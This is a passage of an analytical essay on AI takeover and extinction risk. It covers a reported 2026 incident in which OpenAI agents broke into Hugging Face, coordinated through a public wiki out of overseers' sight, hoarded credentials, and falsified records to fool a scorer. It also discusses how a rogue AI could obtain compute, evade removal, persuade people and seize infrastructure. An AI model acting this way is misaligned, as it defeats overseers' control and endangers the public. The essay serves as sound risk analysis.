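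Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and learned they had already stopped working.

### Misalignment or poor security?

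Amodei regards the incident as early evidence of what misaligned AI agents can do collectively. He warns that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage" (quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his 2026 commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name).

Others attribute the incident mostly to bad engineering. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. He calls the security of the test environment extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the incident negligence and doesn't think it shows a super-capable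 AI going rogue.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were meant to cooperate. Its monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

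But Misra's explanation doesn't make the behaviour aligned. OpenAI wanted agents that cooperated when told to and solved tasks honestly, but the agents it got also cooperated when told not to. Their attempts to cheat became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model, and training then reinforced those attempts. This misalignment came about in much the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Lax security let the agents succeed, but it doesn't explain why they tried. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's own conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did.

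The incident also provides some evidence about instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. The ordinary goal of passing a test had led them to seek general-purpose resources, much as the argument predicts. Survival mattered less to them. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." LeCun is right that these systems show no sign of an animal's survival instinct, but Russell's argument doesn't require one, because staying in operation is useful only as long as it serves the goal.

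### Overstepping a task and seeking lasting power

AI agents have repeatedly overstepped their limits to complete a task, which is different from taking control. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package but broke into its test environment and copied the original. Gulf News reports a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board.

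None of these cases shows an AI system seeking lasting power. The agents at OpenAI came closest when they kept hold of systems they had broken into and passed their notes on to successors as their own runs were ending, but they were trying to pass a test. One of the main coordinators hoped to use Hugging Face's servers to alter its task. It seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection, though its run ended soon afterwards. An agent that valued control for its own sake would have had a strong reason to stay. Agents also falsified some records of their actions in at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined, but the cases it found were small tests of a method for fooling the automated scorer, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

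This is only weak evidence that the agents would never seek lasting power. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI to read most of the material. They didn't examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Many of the agents' runs also stopped abruptly on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so nobody knows what those agents would have done next.

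The line between the two kinds of behaviour may also become harder to draw as tasks get longer. An agent with an hour left has little use for a permanent foothold, but one with a hundred-day project might find it very useful, even if its goal were equally mundane. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, fears a change of this sort. In a passage quoted by Platformer, she writes that another jump in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate them to "try very hard" to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. She expects them to be capable of this within about six months, which is easier to test than her claim about their motives.

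METR has proposed ways to study the motives too. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. For deeper investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. That could show, for example, whether training agents to work together led them to cooperate against instructions, as OpenAI suspects.

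## Could AI take over through computer networks alone?

Cotra worries about a hidden presence inside one AI company, but Dario Amodei warned of a far bigger threat in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that the essay appeared on 12 September, so Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027.

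A botnet is a network of computers and other devices that an attacker has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. A persistent one survives restarts and attempts to remove it. Attackers have long built botnets without AI. In October 2016, a botnet called Mirai, consisting mostly of home cameras and routers, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours in much of the United States. In Amodei's version, AI agents would presumably choose the targets and replace lost devices themselves.

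Amodei based his forecast on how the Hugging Face agents behaved and how fast AI is improving. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him calling the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". He also says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he doesn't think the failure was OpenAI's alone.

He gave few details of how a swarm would get from there to the whole internet, and security professionals quickly complained about this. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched" and said that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show their work. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Deciding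 who may use the web would come much closer to dominance than knocking half of it offline for a day.

### No central switch

Vishal Misra, the Columbia computer scientist who blamed the Hugging Face attack on lax security, doubts that anyone could take over the internet as a whole. He told CBS News that it is a network of networks, with billions of devices connected through millions of routers that come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. An attacker would have "no central switch to flip" and no single operating system to compromise. The internet's designers also meant it to survive the loss of any part.

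This is a good argument against a takeover of the entire internet, but router diversity offers less protection than it seems to. In July 2024 a single faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and knocked out some banks and news outlets worldwide. Routers were as diverse as ever, but many organisations had installed the same security program. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. He thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage.

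Moshe Vardi made a similar point to CBS News, saying that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". His main fear is an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI. Amodei's damage estimate is therefore easier to defend than his phrase about the entire internet.

The 2024 outage ended because engineers went round repairing the machines, and nothing was trying to stop them. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to survive that kind of repair. It would need computing power that its owner couldn't switch off, a way to survive attempts to remove it, money, access to the systems society depends on, and people to do what software can't.

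### Computing power

The Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's computers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, described to Gulf News how agents might stop depending on their developer's computers. An agent could rent hardware from a cloud provider or hack into some. Then nobody could turn it off, he said, because either it would be paying for the service itself or the people paying wouldn't know it was there.

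John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls this "completely unrealistic" for now. The most capable models need huge data centres, and very little hardware in the world could host them. He told CBS News that agents would need human help to get much more hardware, since advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export. Kevin Hamlen, who runs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, thinks the same shortage holds back criminals. He expects the danger to arrive once they have enough dedicated computing power for long enough.

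Infecting millions of ordinary devices wouldn't get an AI around the chip shortage. A hijacked doorbell camera can send junk traffic to a website, but it can't run a leading AI model. The AI would have to run on a small number of powerful machines and send orders to the other devices. The shortage therefore limits how many agents could plan the attack, but has little effect on how many devices they could command.

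The following illustration gives a sense of scale. Its inputs are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so that the model fills 1,000 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, it needs at least 13 chips, or about 16 with room to work. Suppose also that each running copy can handle 50 agents at once, and that the AI has captured 10,000 chips:

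10,000 chips ÷ 16 chips per copy = 625 copies

625 copies × 50 agents per copy = 31,250 agents

A developer with 500,000 of the same chips could run 31,250 copies, or about 1.6 million agents. Its copies would outnumber the runaway system's by fifty to one, and this ratio stays the same however many chips each copy needs. But the advantage is only useful if the developer can trust its own copies, which may be misaligned in the same way, and is willing to take them away from paying customers.

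On the same assumptions, the 1,200 agents involved in July would need 24 copies, or 384 chips. The scarcity of chips therefore offers little protection against another attack of that size from hardware outside the developer's control, but much more against a swarm that tries to monitor and keep control of millions of systems at once.

### Surviving removal

Thickstun said he would find the fears more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems, reappearing in one place as people shut it down in another. The model would have to get its files out of the company that made it, move them to suitable chips and keep running while engineers searched for it.

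The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on skills needed for self-replication and on a simulated network attack. Passing such tests is easier than succeeding in the real world. A model can make a conspicuous mistake in a simulation without consequence, but staff at a real bank may notice it and disconnect the machine. The model would also have to use separate skills in sequence. With a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, it would complete all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It could retry a failed step, but only if the failure hadn't exposed it.

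Agents have already persisted in a weaker sense, by leaving notes. Franzen reports that OpenAI's agents created more than 3,700 identities and left about 18,000 posts on the public wiki they used as a message board. Researchers have since found at least ten other websites that the agents used in similar ways, and nobody knows the full extent. Notes like these remain after a company ends an agent's run, so a later agent can continue its work. But the notes have no effect until another agent reads them, and a company can prevent its agents from doing so by cutting off their internet access.

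Instead of stealing its own files, an AI could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Human attackers already do this, and Anthropic saw several switch to open models after its safeguards got in their way, according to Sabin. However, the downloaded model would be a different system from the runaway AI, often less capable, and would have no particular reason to share the runaway AI's goals.

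### Money and access

Mirai's creators didn't pay for the electricity their hijacked cameras used. A swarm of AI agents is far more expensive to run, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, sees this as an advantage for defenders. If attackers use a commercial model, the company that runs it can watch them and cut them off, while using an open model means paying for the computing power themselves. Either way, he told Sabin, this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

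At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the 10,000 chips in the illustration would cost about $175 million a year. Aguirre suggests that an AI could find ways to get money such as Bitcoin, and ransom payments or fraud might bring in more. But the rent would be due every month, and each theft would give police another lead. Stealing computing power would avoid the rent, but the owner could notice that the data centre had slowed down.

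The most worrying evidence is about breaking into systems. The FBI warned in November 2026 that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free platform that runs AI agents, to automate intrusions since at least August. Sunnucks reports in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* that some of these intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. Researchers at the security start-up Calif used AI to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking a link.

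Defenders can use the same tools. In November Calif also announced that it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies rely on, and Oracle released a fix. But Gulf News notes that while a company like Google can strengthen its defences, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems may take years to do so. A swarm would find the weakest defences in places where failure can endanger lives, though taking over a small waterworks would give it control of only one town's water.

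### Winning people over

Some tasks would still require a person, such as opening an account that needs proof of identity or plugging in a machine. An AI with money could hire people who didn't know what they were working for. Otherwise it would have to persuade people to help, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have tested how persuasive AI can be.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had a neutral chat with an AI.

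The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than untrained people did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after two long coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points.

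The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at noticing which claims were false.

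In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. But five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

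Getting someone to give away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than getting a system administrator to give away a password. The administrator could lose their job or go to prison, and can ask a colleague whether the request seems odd. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already trusts.

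An AI could make up for a low success rate by approaching more people. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing, contacting 3,000 would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. But nearly 3,000 others would have received a suspicious request, and any of them might report it. Because the effect fades, the AI would also find it harder to keep long-term accomplices, though this wouldn't matter if it needed only a single favour.

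### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 led many people to suspect that such an attack had begun. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world for more than 24 hours. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for over four hours. On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had delays processing transactions. One senator, quoted in Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026), said that if this was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world.

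The known causes are ordinary. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a defect that had been in its gateway servers since July. A routine operation sent extra traffic through them when about 14% of their capacity was already out of service. As servers failed, their traffic overloaded the remaining ones, until more than 80% had stopped responding. At the FAA, old telecommunications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and investigators suspected a site where a contractor had been installing a new router. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* describes the three incidents as unrelated.

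AI may have contributed indirectly to some of that month's disruption. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, thinks organisations are breaking things by rushing to fix flaws that AI has found, sometimes with several updates at once. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspects such a rush caused an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also linked the NSA outage to these repairs. The case is weaker for Microsoft. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that the company hadn't said what its summer change was for.

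Official denials alone don't settle the matter. Bri Frost of the cybersecurity firm Cloud Range told Sunnucks that the first public statement almost always rules out a cyberattack, usually before the investigation is over. Microsoft called its findings preliminary, and the FAA was still looking for the root cause when its head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". But Microsoft's account is specific enough for engineers to check by finding the defect in the July code and seeing whether the same traffic brings the servers down again.

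Investigators would need detailed evidence to show that AI agents were responsible. They might find logins that no employee made, programs that nobody at the company installed, or the same tools in several of the affected networks. They would then have to link these to a model, for example through an AI company's records of what its agents were doing at the time. OpenAI had such records in the Hugging Face case. An AI running on stolen chips would leave no records with its developer, so it would be much harder to identify. Several failures in one week are weak evidence of AI involvement because large systems fail often. An intruder that wanted to keep its access would also have good reason to avoid causing noticeable failures, such as email outages.

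### Could people shut it down?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, looks at three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. It might take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse, and buildings would shield many of the computers inside them. Power grids would suffer badly, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and strike back. People would also lose the communications they needed to fight any AI that survived.

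Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread or coordinate. But the diversity that Misra sees as a defence against a takeover would also protect the AI from a shutdown. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. A capable AI might find routes that people had missed. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without using the internet.

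The third measure is to release other AI tools, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other measures, but highly speculative. An AI independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape control. However, it could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find chips wherever it could. This is the same advantage as the fifty-to-one ratio in the illustration.

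Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, which makes prevention more important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better when people know where the AI is running. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already escaped and multiplied. In July, OpenAI's agents were still on OpenAI's computers, and the main obstacle to stopping them was that nobody was watching them.

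Somebody would also have to make the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which RAND rehearsed this. In each of four runs, participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### From networks to the physical world

An AI that controlled important networks could do serious physical harm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI agents could paralyse the internet, but he told CBS News that they might in theory cut off a region by hacking a power station, or by using an authorised person's credentials to order it to shut down. They might also impersonate people and issue false commands. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, says that swarms of agents could steal money, disrupt hospitals and manipulate financial markets.

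An AI that could act only through computer networks would be much less able to build things or hold territory. It might burn out a transformer by remote command, but a crew with a crane would have to install the new one. Staff can run some pumps and valves by hand when the computers fail. The FAA's shutdown led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights on 13 November, and the transportation secretary put the cost in the billions of dollars. About a hundred such days would reach Amodei's damage estimate, but airlines would still own the planes and people would still fly them.

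The AI would also depend on much of what it could attack. Microsoft's outage broke connections that fed OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, according to Protos. Data centres have backup generators, but people have to deliver the fuel, and chips eventually fail and need replacing. The worst case Vermeer considers is an AI that can function without human maintainers, which would require robots and industry as well as networks. Until it had them, an AI that caused a worldwide blackout would soon lose its own power supply. It would gain more by threatening a blackout than by causing one, and it would need living people to comply with the threat.

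## Could AI physically wipe out humanity?

An AI that relied on threats would need most people alive to carry out its demands. Extermination is a different and much harder aim. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would still leave about 820 million alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains in *Extinction of the human species* that a cause of extinction would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

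In May 2025 RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines how AI could wipe out humanity. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

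They also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. This makes the study useful even to people who disagree about an AI's motives, since the number of warheads in the world doesn't depend on them. Vermeer was sceptical of the usual forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and doubted that they help governments.

### Nuclear war

Vermeer doesn't think AI could exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all farmland.

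The death toll could still be enormous. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one group of climate modellers who estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, and another who expect less soot and milder effects. Even under the worse estimate, about three billion people would survive. These estimates apply to today's arsenals, however, and Edward Geist, also of RAND, told a 2024 panel covered by The Debrief that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

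A RAND report describes three ways AI might cause a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Deception looks the easiest for an AI because it requires no launch codes. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this offers little protection if those people believe a false warning.

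### Disease

RAND could not rule out extinction by disease. Vermeer writes that a combination of designed pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But he also points out how many people would survive a disease that killed 99.99% of a population of about 8.2 billion:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 99% of the 820,000 later died of hunger or injury, 8,200 would remain, which might still be enough. But they would be thinly spread. Even before those later deaths, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, who would have to find survivors elsewhere.

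The calculation also assumes that everyone catches the disease. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, 8.2 million people would survive even a disease that killed everyone who caught it. That is ten times as many survivors as in Vermeer's example, so isolation protects the species more than imperfect lethality does. RAND treats communities that cut themselves off as the main obstacle to extinction. An AI would have to find these communities and kill them some other way while the societies that maintained its hardware were collapsing.

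Past epidemics have fallen far short of causing human extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but that population survived. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Designed diseases might be worse, but he thinks they too would be more likely to cause extinction in combination with something else than on their own.

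### Heating the planet

RAND's analysis found that ordinary global warming would also fall short of wiping out humanity, since people could move to cooler places, including the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people.

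The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify its hypothesis, though it says the role AI would play is unclear. Only the nuclear case clearly supported the hypothesis, so the overall result is less comforting than Vermeer's remark that it would be "very hard" for AI to get rid of us all.

Secrecy is probably the weakest part of the warming scenario. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Making 300 million tonnes of a gas over fifty years would mean making 6 million tonnes a year, more than 400 times that increase. People would notice, and the scheme would fail as long as they could still shut down the factories.

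An AI could also combine methods. According to the RAND report, a disease would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived. The report adds that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that catastrophes are more dangerous together, but still considers total extinction "a very high bar".

### Four capabilities

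RAND concluded that an AI would fail to exterminate humanity unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Current systems are some way from that. They are furthest along on persuasion, where AI has already beaten champion debaters, and probably furthest behind on surviving without people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that, to do so, AI would have to become much better at planning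 over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Intent, the first item on RAND's list, is the most disputable, since people harmed gorillas without wanting to get rid of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar danger from AI, in which a highly capable system changes the Earth's environment for its own purposes and people die out because it is indifferent to them. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent is convincing for the cases RAND studied, since making 300 million tonnes of an exotic gas would have to be deliberate. But the claim doesn't extend to an AI with enough industrial capacity to transform the planet for other reasons.

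### Extermination after a takeover

The main criticism of the RAND study is that it tests the harder case, in which an AI has to kill everyone while people still run governments, laboratories and armies, and could organise against it. An AI that had already taken control would face no such resistance. It could make the gases openly, over centuries if necessary, and look for isolated communities one at a time.

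Taking control also requires far fewer deaths than extermination. Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940, after losing fewer than a hundred of its nearly four million people. The Danes gave up because they expected to lose, and a population that believed an AI could destroy its cities might also surrender.

This criticism is right that the obstacles RAND describes can't be treated as permanent, because most of them, including monitoring, quarantine and military defence, depend on people being in charge. But it applies only once an AI has taken control, so it doesn't show that extermination is likely. An AI that acts only through computer networks would struggle to take control. If it succeeded, it would still need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it. Germany controlled Denmark for five years and did not try to exterminate the population as a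 whole, although it did try to kill Denmark's Jews, most of whom escaped to Sweden with their neighbours' help.

### Could people even list the methods?

RAND's team chose three known methods, and a much more intelligent AI might find others. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report from September 2026, Stuart Russell compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees. If you asked chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out, he says, they "probably wouldn't be able to give you all the right answers". His example is an AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere, though he stresses that such fears don't concern current systems.

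Russell's general claim seems impossible to test, because however many methods researchers rule out, the AI might use one they haven't considered. The claim is a good reason not to treat RAND's list as complete, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an unknown method is to exist.

People do have one advantage over the chimpanzees, which is that they know a good deal of physics. Any method needs materials and time, and for a specific proposal we can estimate how much. The atmosphere holds about 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen. Removing half of it would make the air at sea level about as hard to live on as the air at 5,500 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. The world's mines, farms and forests now supply about 100 billion tonnes of material a year. Suppose an AI took over all of that and made every tonne absorb a tonne of oxygen:

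600 trillion tonnes ÷ 100 billion tonnes a year = 6,000 years

At today's scale, the idea is absurd. But if the AI's industry doubled in size every year, it would finish in the thirteenth year. The result depends almost entirely on how fast machines could build more machines, so Russell's example would be a real worry only if an AI had an industry that could grow without people.

### Drones and robots

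Militaries gave some control of weapons to machines long before modern AI. Since about 1980 warships have carried guns that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would be too slow. These guns defend a small area against a narrow class of target. In 2021 United Nations experts reported that forces in Libya had used attack drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though the report didn't establish whether the drones had killed anyone that way. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can fly the last stretch alone after an operator picks the target, so that radio jamming doesn't stop them.

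The US Defense Department's policy, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot. An operator who has a few seconds to approve a machine's choice of target may add very little judgment. As far as the public knows, no country has put an AI in general command of its forces, but armies keep much about their use of AI secret.

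With today's hardware, a takeover could not realistically begin with a robot uprising in which machines fight people for territory. The world had more than four million industrial robots at the end of 2024, but most were arms attached to a factory floor. Ukraine alone made more than two million drones that year, but a typical small drone flies for less than an hour before someone has to change the battery and load another explosive. An AI that seized every drone in an army could fly each one only once unless the soldiers kept helping.

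In their Robot Insurgency exercise, Smith and colleagues imagined an AI attack set 12 to 18 months in the future. A cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that AI agents carried it out, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Many participants said that current capabilities would be inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

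The designers wrote the agents' spread into the story, so the exercise isn't evidence that such an attack could succeed. It is more informative about how people might respond. During the first turn, the participants didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they couldn't do both. An AI seeking to do great harm by force might achieve more by getting two armies to fight each other than by commanding its own robots. Russell similarly thinks an AI might cause a nuclear war by hacking into early warning systems.

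Armies may also need fewer human crews. They are buying more machines that can choose a route, and sometimes a target, because soldiers are scarce and radio links are easy to jam. If an AI got into a network that sends these machines orders, it could use them.

### Would AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Russell thinks that for the next year or two, the risk from people misusing AI is higher than the risk from AI itself. Many researchers worry most about biology, because a capable AI might let an ordinary person do what used to take an expert.

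The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI, with access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use the AI models.

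Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't detect even a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate three-quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and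 the people with AI found the AI less helpful as the weeks went on.

One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text, such as handling delicate samples. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND later examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because better models may well make fewer mistakes, although they won't improve a novice's manual skills. The models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026.

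People benefit much more from AI when they work entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience made a difference, but very few of their participants had much experience.

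An attacker also needs a motive as well as the ability. David Manheim, who heads a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise. The same article quotes Amodei's fear that AI will supply the expertise. The standard example of a group with the motive is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members and tried to make biological weapons, but its best-known attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people. With a capable AI it might have killed many more, but it would still have faced the problem of reaching everyone.

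### What the companies have found

AI companies promise to add stronger safeguards once a model's ability to help cause biological harm reaches a set threshold. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI also added safeguards that July for its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions were precautions, so they are consistent with the weak results of the trial held that summer.

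Evidence from actual use is also ambiguous. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts among its users over 30 days, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. It couldn't tell whether any of these users intended harm. The people in its five case studies were working scientists who had evaded its controls, and the same experiments can be used for vaccine research or a weapons programme. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety is more alarmed, telling The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that he expects a major disruption within the next year, which could be another large hack or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident".

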